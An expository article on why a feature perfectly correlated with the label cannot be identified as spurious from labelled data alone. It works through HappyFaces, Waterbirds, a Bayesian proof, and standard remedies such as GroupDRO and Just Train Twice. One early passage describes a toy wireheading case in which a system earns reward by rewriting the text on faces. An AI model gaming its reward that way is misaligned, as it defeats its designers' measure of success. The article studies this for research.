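# Why a perfectly correlated feature cannot be identified as spurious from training data alone

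## Two features that always occur together

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by what they show. Designers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect example inputs, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule reproducing those answers. The rule is useful only if it also gives right answers for new inputs. It can fail to do so when an accidental property of the examples accompanies the property the designer had in mind, a link that machine-learning researchers call a spurious correlation. Usually some examples have one property without the other, which helps distinguish the two. In the limiting case, the two properties occur together in every example, and both account for the answers equally well.

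The HappyFaces dataset is a simple example of two features that always occur together in the labeled data. Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, released it to test image classifiers. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labeled images, every smiling face has HAPPY written on it and every other face has SAD. A rule that uses only the face therefore classifies all the labeled images correctly, and so does a rule that uses only the word.

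A *feature* is a property that one can read off an input. The expression on the face is one feature of a HappyFaces picture and the written word is another. A *label* is the answer attached to a training input, here "happy" or "sad". It is easy to confuse the label with the written word, since they look alike. But the word is part of the picture and will still be there when somebody uses the finished classifier, whereas the label comes from whoever prepared the data and exists only for training. Sorting the labelled pictures by their two features leaves half the table empty:

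| | Word is HAPPY | Word is SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Face is smiling** | pictures, all with the label "happy" | no pictures |
| **Face is not smiling** | no pictures | pictures, all with the label "sad" |

A smiling face marked SAD belongs to one of the empty cells. The face rule gives "happy" and the word rule gives "sad". For a frowning face marked HAPPY, the answers are reversed. An input on which two features disagree is a *conflict input*, whether or not anyone has labelled it. The labelled part of HappyFaces contains no conflict inputs, so the two rules give the same answer for every picture in it.

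Both rules are *hypotheses*, meaning candidate rules that assign an answer to every possible input, including kinds of input that never appeared in training. If a rule only had to cover the two filled cells, the face rule and the word rule would be the same. Other hypotheses also fit every labelled picture, such as "happy only if the face smiles and the word is HAPPY" and "happy if the face smiles or the word is HAPPY".

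Whether "happy" is the correct answer for a glum face marked HAPPY depends on what the designer wanted. It is wrong if the program is meant to recognise emotions, but correct if it is meant to extract text from images. The *intended feature* is the one the designer wants the model (the trained classifier) to base its answer on. An *incidental feature* accompanies the intended one in the training data but is not the one the designer wants the model to use. The expression is therefore the intended feature in the emotion project and the incidental feature in the text project, even though the training data is identical.

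The example began as a toy model of a worry about more capable systems. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, presents it as a small case of wireheading, in which a system gets its reward by manipulating the signal that is supposed to track success. The system's reward depends on pictures labeled "happy" and "sad". Once the system can change the text on the pictures it produces, sad faces marked HAPPY begin to appear. There was no need to distinguish the expression from the text until then.

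HappyFaces also has an unlabelled part and a scoring part. The unlabelled pictures come from all four cells, and the *mix rate* is the share of them that are conflict inputs. The scoring part has equal numbers from each cell. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which cell each unlabelled picture belongs to. An algorithm that produced the word rule twice would score 75 per cent, because the rule is always right as a word classifier and right half the time as a face classifier. Some algorithms use the unlabelled pictures to score much higher.

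Counting only two features is already a choice, as Armstrong points out with another toy dataset, double MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the double version stacks one digit on another, so a zero above a zero is labeled "zero" and a one above a one is labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the images could also be sorted by the upper left curve of a zero, its upper right curve, or any other piece of either digit. Armstrong tells AXRP that there are hundreds of such features. HappyFaces also has more than two, such as the corners of the mouth and the first letter of the word. The two-by-two table is therefore a simplification, but a harmless one here, because counting more features adds candidate rules and removes none.

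A general definition has to refer to more than the pictures in hand, because a particular set might lack conflict inputs by luck. The *training distribution* is the process that generates the training inputs, described by how probable each kind of input is. Two features have a *perfect correlation* when they agree on every input that the training distribution can produce. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this complete correlation and express it with the Pearson correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

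$$\rho_{p_S}(C_1(x), C_2(x)) = 1$$

Here $p_S$ is the training distribution, $x$ is an input, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are functions that return 0 or 1 for each input. On HappyFaces, $C_1$ could be 1 for a smile and $C_2$ could be 1 for the word HAPPY. A correlation coefficient of 1 means that all the points lie on one rising line. If both features take only the values 0 and 1, and both values occur, that line must be $C_1 = C_2$, so the formula is equivalent to the definition in words. The problem becomes visible on a second distribution, the one the classifier is used on, where the features sometimes disagree and the coefficient falls below 1.

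Daniels and colleagues call the right answer in this situation "fundamentally underspecified". The term comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models equally accurate on data like their training data often behave very differently in real use.

### Waterbirds, with and without its exceptions

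Most research on spurious correlation concerns data that do contain exceptions, and one of its most familiar test sets is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs along their outlines and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, got the label "waterbird", and all other species got "landbird". The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set the team put 95 per cent of the waterbirds on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. The type of bird is the intended feature and the background is the incidental one. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a method for this kind of data, gives the number of training pictures in each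 cell:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

No cell is empty this time. A rule that goes by the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures and wrong on the other 240, so the labels are evidence against it. A conflict input that is in the training set with its label is a *counterexample*, and the counterexamples form the *minority group*. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) counts two minority groups in Waterbirds, one for each of the small cells. Two features that agree on most training inputs but not all have a *partial correlation*. Statisticians use this phrase differently, for the association that remains between two quantities after they adjust for others.

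In the test set, half the landbirds and half the waterbirds are on land and the rest are on water, so the accuracy of the background rule drops from 95 per cent to 50. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set because one with the training proportions would have held too few of the rare pictures for a reliable estimate. They could do this only because they made the pictures themselves. Their main measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and feature the model handles worst. A model can do badly by this measure even if its average accuracy is very high.

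Waterbirds also shows the difference between a training set and a training distribution. Twenty pictures drawn at random from a source with 5 per cent exceptions will contain no exceptions about 36 per cent of the time. Such a batch looks exactly like one from a perfectly correlated source, but drawing more pictures will eventually produce a waterbird in a forest, whereas the source of the labelled HappyFaces pictures will never produce a smile marked SAD.

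Researchers still use the set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a version with corrected labels. As the corrections show, a label can differ from the feature it is meant to record, so even the bird rule may not match every label in the original.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned Waterbirds into a problem like HappyFaces by keeping only the two large cells of the training data. They called the result Waterbirds-CC, for complete correlation. Going by the counts above, this discards 240 pictures, or one in twenty, and these are the only ones the background rule gets wrong. With the other two cells empty, the background rule fits the labels as well as the bird rule does.

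The same operation can be much more drastic. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which researchers often take hair colour as the intended feature and gender as the incidental one. Daniels and colleagues use a version whose labelled part has only blond women and dark-haired men. Experimenters created this perfect correlation. In the original training data, women who are not blond are the largest of the four groups, with 71,629 of 162,770 pictures.

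It is fair to doubt whether perfect correlation ever occurs outside a laboratory. In the best-known medical case, the correlation is only partial. Lee and colleagues cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many, but not all, of the patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) have a chest drain, which is the treatment for the condition. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the people it is meant for.

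Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, offer a better candidate, the concept of death. For most of history a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went together, and people defined death by the heart because a heartbeat is easy to check. Heart surgery separated these features, since a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI trained on the old definition that arrests transplant surgeons. The features may not always have occurred together in the historical record, but a collection of cases from before such surgery would have looked much like the HappyFaces table, with "the heart has stopped" and "the brain is decaying" fitting the data about equally well as accounts of who was dead.

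### The claim

A feature is *spurious* when people ought not to rely on its link with the label. The claim examined here is that labels do not distinguish between perfectly correlated features. Every labelled HappyFaces picture that fits the face rule also fits the word rule, so collecting more of them gives no reason to prefer either rule. If the claim is right, anyone who calls the written word spurious is drawing on something besides the labelled pictures.

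*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) states that training data alone do not always reveal whether a feature is spurious or will carry over to new data. The stronger claim for perfectly correlated features is that training data alone never reveal this. The two projects described earlier give a first reason to take the stronger claim seriously. If the designer of the emotion recogniser gives the pictures to the designer of the text extractor, the word becomes the intended feature and the expression becomes the spurious one, while every picture and label stays the same.

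## Why no amount of such data can tell them apart

The example of the two designers who share one set of pictures contains most of a proof. To complete it, let $c(x)$ be 1 if the face in picture $x$ smiles and 0 if it does not, and let $s(x)$ be 1 if the word is HAPPY and 0 if it is SAD. The label $y$ is 1 for "happy" and 0 for "sad". The training source produces picture $x$ with probability $P(x)$, and perfect correlation means that $c(x) = s(x)$ whenever $P(x) > 0$.

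Now take two possible worlds with the same source of pictures. In the face world, whoever prepares the data labels each picture by its expression, so $y = c(x)$. In the word world that person goes by the text, so $y = s(x)$. If the pictures are independent draws, a training set $D$ of $n$ labelled pictures has this probability in the face world:

$$P(D \mid \text{face}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i)\,[\,y_i = c(x_i)\,]$$

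The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. The formula for the word world has $s(x_i)$ in place of $c(x_i)$ and is otherwise the same. Every picture in the set came from the source, and on those pictures $c$ and $s$ are equal, so the two products agree factor by factor. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, and here it is exactly 1. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

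$$\frac{P(\text{face} \mid D)}{P(\text{word} \mid D)} = 1 \times \frac{P(\text{face})}{P(\text{word})}$$

Someone who starts out thinking the labels are nine times as likely to follow the face as the word will still think so after ten million pictures. Each picture is equally probable under both rules, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Large samples usually help because small differences compound. If each picture were just 1% more probable under the face rule, a thousand pictures would multiply the odds in its favour by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. The rule behind these labels is not *identifiable*, meaning that the data distribution does not determine it, so no amount of data would be enough to work it out.

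Labelling mistakes do not help tell the two worlds apart if they are equally common in both. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\eta$. The probability of a set of $n$ examples with $k$ wrong labels then includes the same factor, $\eta^k(1-\eta)^{n-k}$, in either world, because the label "sad" on a smiling face marked HAPPY is wrong whether the true label depends on the expression or the text.

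Labels can offer clues if people make mistakes at different rates when judging faces and reading words. Suppose that people misjudge expressions 5 per cent of the time but misread words only 1 per cent of the time. If 5 labels out of 100 contradict their pictures, the data favour the face by about 62 to 1. If only one does, they favour the word by about 12 to 1. Wrong labels that cluster on faint smiles would also be a clue. But using these clues requires already knowing how people go wrong when they judge faces and when they read words, and the labelled pictures do not provide that knowledge.

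### Errors on conflict inputs

A learning rule is any procedure that turns a training set into a classifier, whether it trains a neural network or relies on a committee examining printed images. Each training set has the same probability in both worlds, so each classifier that the procedure might produce does too. This remains true if the procedure involves chance, such as random starting weights, or starts from a network trained on other images, as long as that earlier training was the same in both worlds.

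Now give the finished classifier a smiling face marked SAD. Let $q$ be the probability, over all possible training sets and any randomness in training, that the answer is "happy". That answer is right in the face world and wrong in the word world, so

$$\text{error}_{\text{face}} + \text{error}_{\text{word}} = (1 - q) + q = 1$$

The two error rates add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure gets this picture wrong at least half the time. The same holds for the average over any collection of conflict inputs. A procedure that always arrives at the face rule has an error rate of 0 in one world and 1 in the other. Tossing a coin gives one half in each, which is the best possible worst case. The procedure may still be right every time in the actual world, if it happens to arrive at the rule the designer intended.

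*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a version of this for inputs that consist of two numbers, either of which could be the intended feature. When the numbers point to different labels, the correct label under one reading is the opposite of the correct label under the other, so a classifier gets each such input right under exactly one reading. Alavi calls the underlying fact folklore.

The practical effect depends on how common conflict inputs are. If they make up a share $m$ of the classifier's inputs, its overall error is at least $m/2$ in one of the worlds. Half of the pictures in the scoring part of HappyFaces are conflict inputs, so in one world at least a quarter of the answers are wrong. This is also why an algorithm that produces the same classifier twice scores 75 per cent.

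The construction also appears in finance. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models a market that switches between calm and crisis, with training data only from calm periods. Two such markets can produce identical calm data but behave differently in a crisis. Poudel proves that every learner has a minimum extra error proportional to the chance of entering a crisis, whatever the sample size.

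### Remedies that use the same data

Most standard safeguards against a bad classifier only reuse the labelled data, so they are part of the learning rule and the bound already covers them.

The most common check is to hold back, say, a fifth of the labelled pictures, train on the rest and measure accuracy on that fifth. The held-back pictures come from the same two filled cells, so the face rule and the word rule both score 100 per cent. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this with a different fifth each time, and the two rules tie every time. Lee and colleagues point out more generally that predictions on samples from the training distribution, including held-out ones, cannot distinguish between rules that all do nearly perfectly on it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data is not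 a reliable guide for choosing a model to use on unfamiliar data.

Reweighting makes rare examples count for more in training. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes a version in which each group contributes equally to the training objective. On the original Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Waterbirds-CC has no waterbirds on land, so there are no examples of that group to reweight.

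Another kind of reweighting weights the labelled examples so that they resemble the unlabelled inputs the classifier will be used on. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the training data for the two tasks look the same.

A larger model can represent more rules, so the set of rules that fit the labels can grow but not shrink. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports an experiment that trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated ones the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A larger model, first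 trained on a much bigger collection, reached 86.2 per cent on ordinary photographs. Across its 30 copies, the standard deviation was again about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. ImageNet has no built-in perfect correlation, so this is a milder problem than the one in HappyFaces, but the larger model still had it.

Collecting data in more places helps only if the correlation fails in some of them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study methods that compare *environments*, parts of the data gathered under different conditions, such as different hospitals or years. They use $\gamma$ to measure how far the incidental features shift from one environment to another. When $\gamma$ is zero, the intended part of the input can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. A few environments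 that differ can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

### Counting the rules that fit

The two-world argument needs only two rules, but more than two survive the labelled pictures. HappyFaces has two empty cells, and a rule is free to give either answer in each, which makes four combinations:

| Rule | Smile marked SAD | No smile marked HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| **Face** | happy | sad |
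| **Word** | sad | happy |
| **Both** (smile and HAPPY) | sad | sad |
| **Either** (smile or HAPPY) | happy | happy |

Suppose that every happy picture also had a yellow border and every sad one a blue border. Three two-valued features make eight cells. The labelled pictures still fill only two of them. A rule can label each of the six empty cells either way, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit the data. Only three of these follow a single feature. The others are combinations, such as "happy if at least two of the three features indicate happy". With $k$ features, $2^{2^k - 2}$ rules fit, which is 16,384 for four features and more than a billion for five. Armstrong's double digits have hundreds of features. These counts are low, because they assume that a rule treats all pictures in a cell alike.

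Each column of the table contains "happy" twice and "sad" twice, so any classifier, averaged over the four rules, is right on exactly half of the conflict inputs. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern the performance of learning algorithms averaged over all possible situations. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains them by pairing each distribution on which a classifier does well on unseen points with an inverse one on which it does badly. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) uses the example of three days with two possible outcomes a day, which gives eight possible histories. Any given level of error occurs in the same number of these histories for every learning algorithm.

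Such theorems assume that all situations are equally likely, and critics can fairly object that the real world is not like that. Hardly anybody would expect a designer to want "happy only if exactly one of the three features is present, or all three". The two-world argument does not depend on this assumption. Whatever odds we assign to the two worlds at the start, the labelled pictures do not change them.

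### Underspecification and near-optimal sets

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a whole training pipeline, meaning the data, the type of model and the training procedure. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar accuracy on data like the training data. They write $\mathcal{F}$ for all the predictors available to the pipeline and $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the near-optimal ones. This is a problem when the predictors in $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on other kinds of data, because the pipeline has no basis for choosing among them.

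One skin-lesion classifier failed in a different way, by relying on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may reflect information that is missing from the rest of the image, so a classifier that ignored it would be less accurate on the training images. HappyFaces has no such conflict, since the face rule is already perfect on the training distribution. Its data instead lack *positivity*, the statistical requirement that every relevant combination of features have some chance of occurring.

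An epidemic gives a numerical example. The standard model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine little besides that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days and a rate of 0.4 with 10 days both give growth of 0.3 a day. But about 23 per cent of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 40 per cent in the second. To choose between such pairs, epidemiologists use another kind of data, such as how long patients carry the virus.

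The same paper describes a case from genetics in which the correlation is natural and nearly perfect. Some genetic variants occur together so regularly that a formula for predicting a trait can use any of them. The team built 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure by picking different variants from each correlated cluster. All of them worked about equally well for British participants in a large health study. Their performance varied much more for the other participants, and a formula's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

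Lee and colleagues give the near-optimal set a formal definition, in which $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average penalty for the mistakes of predictor $f$ on distribution $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

On HappyFaces the set contains all four rules even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

Statisticians knew before deep learning that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting testimony, and many researchers now call such a set of models the Rashomon set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) applied the idea to predictions of reoffending, using a well-known set of criminal-justice records. It found that a model only 1 per cent less accurate than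 the best one could disagree with it on over 17 per cent of predictions. For 44 per cent of predictions, at least one near-optimal model gave a different answer from the best one.

But their measures count disagreements on the training examples, where the face rule and the word rule always agree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) has a more fitting category, decision-basis multiplicity, for near-optimal models that rely on different input features. Teney and colleagues instead compare predictions on unfamiliar data. Their degree of underspecification is the share of the model space taken up by models that fit the training data but almost always disagree elsewhere. Read literally, this definition is too strict for HappyFaces, where the two rules disagree on only half of a balanced test set.

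Later work mostly searches the set of near-optimal models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches for less discriminatory models that are about equally accurate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) approximates the set by training many models on resampled data with different settings and seeds, to find people who get conflicting predictions. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses doctors' experience to constrain underspecified models of prostate cancer.

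Training many models is an unreliable way to detect the problem, because they may all learn the same rule. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found the equivalent in language models that write programs from incomplete descriptions. When a model wrote ten programs per task, all ten behaved alike in 50.3 to 73.0 per cent, depending on the model, of the underspecified tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Likewise, if fifty networks trained on HappyFaces all followed the word, their agreement would make the problem look well specified.

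### Dropping the conditions

The proof requires the correlation to be perfect in the training distribution. If it is perfect only in the sample, more data will help. With exceptions at a rate of 5 per cent, a set of $n$ pictures contains none with probability $0.95^n$, in which case the learner again cannot tell the worlds apart. Its error on conflict inputs is then at least $0.95^n/2$ in one of the worlds. This lower bound is 18 per cent for 20 pictures and 0.3 per cent for 100. In Poudel's market, too, the unavoidable error shrinks as data from crises accumulate.

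A sample alone cannot establish that a correlation is perfect. If 3,000 pictures contain no exception, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that exceptions are rarer than about one in 1,000. The correlation in HappyFaces is known to be perfect because Aligned AI made the pictures.

The proof also assumes that the two features can disagree on some input. But "has three equal sides" and "has three equal angles" agree on every triangle, so a triangle classifier makes the same predictions whichever one it uses.

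An algorithm can find both the expression and the word in the pictures, and unlabelled conflict inputs can show it that the two sometimes disagree. But an unlabelled picture has the same probability, $P(x)$, whether the true label depends on the expression or the word, so these pictures leave the likelihood ratio at 1. The HappyFaces announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, therefore has the algorithm build both classifiers and then ask a human which one is right.

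Cropping the word out of every picture would remove the ambiguity, because a learner would have only the face to go by. Commenters under the announcement treated this as cheating, since whoever crops the picture already knows what the features are. Cropping out the face would be just as easy, but it would ruin the emotion recogniser.

The argument also assumes that the pictures come from the same source in both worlds, which is easier to overlook. A designer interested in emotions might photograph hundreds of people and use one typeface throughout, while a designer interested in text might photograph a few people and use many typefaces. $P(x)$ would then differ between the worlds and no longer cancel, so the pictures would be evidence about the labels. But that evidence depends on a belief about how designers collect data, which has to come from outside the pictures.

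When all the conditions hold, the missing information is which feature the label follows, and the amount is small. One yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between the face rule and the word rule, two are enough for the four rules in the table, and six are enough for the 64. A correct label on a single smiling face marked SAD would provide one of those answers.

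## What a few counterexamples reveal

Suppose the labelled pictures include one smiling face marked SAD, and its label is "happy". If labels are never wrong, this picture rules out the word rule, under which its label would be "sad". Pictures in which the face and the word agree leave the likelihood ratio of the face rule to the word rule at 1, however many there are, but this single counterexample makes it infinite.

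The same picture also rules out "happy only if the face smiles and the word is HAPPY", but not "happy if the face smiles or the word is HAPPY", which gives the right label here. More smiling faces marked SAD would not rule out this second rule, because a counterexample can only separate rules that give it different labels, and this rule gives the same label as the face rule for all of them. Ruling it out requires a picture from the other empty cell, a glum face marked HAPPY with the label "sad".

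Real labels do contain mistakes. Suppose, as before, that each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, whatever the picture shows. In the face world, the label "happy" on a smiling face marked SAD is correct and has probability $1-\eta$. In the word world it is a mistake and has probability $\eta$. Everything else about the picture cancels, so the counterexample multiplies the odds in favour of the face by

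$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, each counterexample multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favour of the feature its label follows. Three counterexamples whose labels all follow the face give $19^3$, or 6,859 to 1. Opposing labels cancel one for one, so four that follow the face and one that follows the word also give 6,859 to 1. Someone who initially thinks the word is nine times as likely as the face would favour the face by about 2 to 1 after one counterexample and by about 762 to 1 after three. Noisier labels require more counterexamples. Odds above 1,000 to 1 require two agreeing counterexamples if 1 per cent of labels are wrong, five if 20 per cent are wrong, and eighteen if 40 per cent are wrong.

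This calculation needs a value for $\eta$, which we can estimate from the ordinary pictures. Wrong labels on them don't help us choose between the rules, but they show how often labels are wrong. Suppose there are 999 ordinary pictures and one counterexample that follows the face, and every noise rate is equally likely at the start. The counterexample then favors the face rule by 1,000 to 1 if all 999 ordinary labels are right, and by about 19 to 1 if 50 of them are wrong.

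Both figures assume that mistakes are independent of one another and no more common on conflict inputs than elsewhere, and either assumption can fail. If one person labelled all three counterexamples after misreading the instructions, they provide little more evidence than one would. A hurried labeller is also especially likely to mislabel a smiling face marked SAD. If half of the labels on such pictures are mistakes, the factor is 1 and no number of these counterexamples will help. Counterexamples can mislead even when every label is correct, depending on how the exceptions arose.

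### A thousand pictures without an exception

Often a designer looks through the data and finds no conflict input. If exceptions occur at rate $p$, a sample of $n$ independent pictures contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a thousand pictures, this probability is about 1 in 23,000 if $p$ is 1 per cent, 5 per cent if $p$ is 0.3 per cent, 37 per cent if $p$ is 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent if $p$ is 0.01 per cent. With the customary cut-off of 5 per cent, a thousand pictures without an exception are compatible with any rate up to about 0.3 per cent. The rule of three approximates this limit as $3/n$.

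Such a sample rules out exceptions as frequent as the 5 per cent in Waterbirds, but not rare ones, and only for pictures from the same source. Another million pictures from that source might include as many as 3,000 conflict inputs, while pictures from elsewhere could include any number.

Waiting for counterexamples makes sense only if the correlation is perfect in the sample but not in the distribution. If 0.3 per cent of pictures are counterexamples, the first appears after 333 pictures on average, and a second thousand has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. At 0.01 per cent, it takes about 30,000 pictures to get three. If the correlation is truly perfect, no counterexample will ever appear. A designer who has seen a thousand pictures without a counterexample cannot tell these cases apart, and printing SAD on a few smiling faces is usually much easier than collecting enough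 pictures to find out.

Rare counterexamples can also be hard to distinguish from labelling mistakes. A set of a thousand pictures might contain about 3 counterexamples and 50 ordinary pictures with the wrong label. Anyone who can read both the expression and the word can tell the two kinds apart at once, but an algorithm that looks only for surprising labels will find mostly mistakes.

### What the standard remedies compute

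Most remedies for spurious correlation work by giving counterexamples more influence. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, implemented the best-known ones side by side. The simplest, group balancing, draws every training batch with equal numbers from each combination of label and feature. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, looks for the model $f$ whose worst group is as good as possible:

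$$\min_f \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while the group's average penalty is high. Both methods need a group label for each picture.

Just Train Twice does not use those records. It briefly trains an ordinary model, lists the training pictures this model gets wrong, adds copies of them to the data and trains a second model. The list stands in for the minority group. This is reasonable if the first model relied on the background, because the list will then include the waterbirds in forests.

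Deep feature reweighting keeps a trained network and refits only its last layer, which turns the network's internal measurements of a picture into an answer. The rationale is that ordinary training captures both the bird and the background but weights them badly. The refit uses a small set with equal numbers from each group, usually taken from validation data held back from training. The main training set can therefore lack counterexamples, as long as the small set has them.

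Two recent methods try to detect the incidental feature without being told what it is. *Let Samples Speak*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, averages the network's internal measurements of each class's examples to get a centre for that class. If most circles in a dataset are red and most stars are purple, a purple circle can be nearer to the centre of the stars than to that of the circles. The method treats such examples as a sign of a spurious feature. Its mathematical model assumes that the incidental feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, strictly between 0.5 and 1, and is $B$ times as strong as the intended feature. Ignoring noise, an example whose incidental feature disagrees with its label is nearer to the other class's centre when $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. At $\rho = 0.95$, this happens once $B$ exceeds about 1.05.

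Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface cues, each as a short program that returns true or false. After statistical checks that the cue $b$ goes with some label $y_k$, the test turns to the training examples that have the cue but a different label, and measures how often the classifier answers $y_k$ anyway:

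$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid b(x) = 1,\; y \neq y_k)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer. If this rate is significantly higher than the rate for examples without the cue, the classifier probably relies on the cue. For the word HAPPY, the formula asks what share of the pictures with that word and the label "sad" the classifier calls "happy". The labelled part of HappyFaces has no such pictures, and every other method on the list runs into the same gap:

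| Method | Step that needs counterexamples | What it computes on the labelled HappyFaces pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Group balancing** | Drawing equal numbers from each cell | Nothing to draw from two cells; the other two give ordinary training |
| **GroupDRO** | Finding the group with the highest average penalty | 0/0 for the empty cells; zero for the word rule on the filled ones |
| **Just Train Twice** | Listing the first model's mistakes | An empty list if that model follows the word, so the second run repeats the first |
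| **Deep feature reweighting** | Refitting the last layer on balanced data | Any split of weight between expression and word, since the two always agree |
| **Class centres** | Finding examples nearer to another class | No strays, so the method masks the class out |
| **UNMASK** | Measuring $r_{\text{present}}$ | 0/0 |

None of these results indicates a spurious feature. The class-centre method gives the same output for a dataset with no incidental feature, so when it flags nothing, either there is no such feature or the feature is perfectly correlated with the label.

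The first model in Just Train Twice rarely produces an empty list of errors, because it also misclassifies faint smiles and pictures with the wrong label. The second run then concentrates on these examples. This is a problem even when counterexamples exist. Joshi and colleagues found that training for the worst group is sensitive to even a small fraction of wrong labels. A short list can also be a problem. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their tests on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, because the first model got only about 3 per cent of the examples wrong, too few for the second run to converge.

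With its standard settings, UNMASK would drop the word HAPPY before calculating $r_{\text{present}}$. It filters out any cue that appears in more than 90 per cent of the examples with its label, on the assumption that such a common cue is probably part of what the label means. HAPPY and the smile both appear in every example labelled "happy", so the filter would treat the word as part of the label's meaning, which is correct for the text extractor but wrong for the emotion recogniser.

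The cut-off also matters in real data. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. One cue, that the two sentences share more than two words, appeared in 88.5 per cent of the pairs labelled as implications, just below the cut-off. Removing it lowered the probability that BERT, a widely used language model, gave to the implication label by 15 percentage points on average, the largest effect among the ten cues tested.

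That measurement came from UNMASK's causal verification stage, in which one language model edits the cue out of a text and another checks that the text still fits its label. This method works without counterexamples, but it depends on the second model's check. Removing the word from a HappyFaces picture and declaring the label unchanged, without such a check, would assume that the word doesn't determine the label, which is what we are trying to find out.

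### Learning from the exceptions

A model may not make use of the counterexamples in its training set. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) studied inputs with an intended feature, an incidental feature that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and random details unique to each example. They scaled up the incidental feature fivefold so that the model would learn it first. When the inputs had no random details, the model learned the incidental feature and then switched to the intended one, because nothing else could account for the remaining 10 per cent. When the details were included, the model used them to memorise the exceptions and kept relying on the incidental feature. The researchers also proved that, for a linear model and under certain conditions on the size of the data and the strength of the features, training accuracy can approach 100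 per cent while the answers on new inputs follow the incidental feature almost entirely.

In Waterbirds, the equivalent rule is "go by the background, except for these 240 pictures". The counterexamples rule out using the background alone, but they don't rule out this longer rule, because it fits every label. Rejecting it requires a preference for rules without lists of exceptions. Hardly anyone would object to that preference, but it does not come from the labels.

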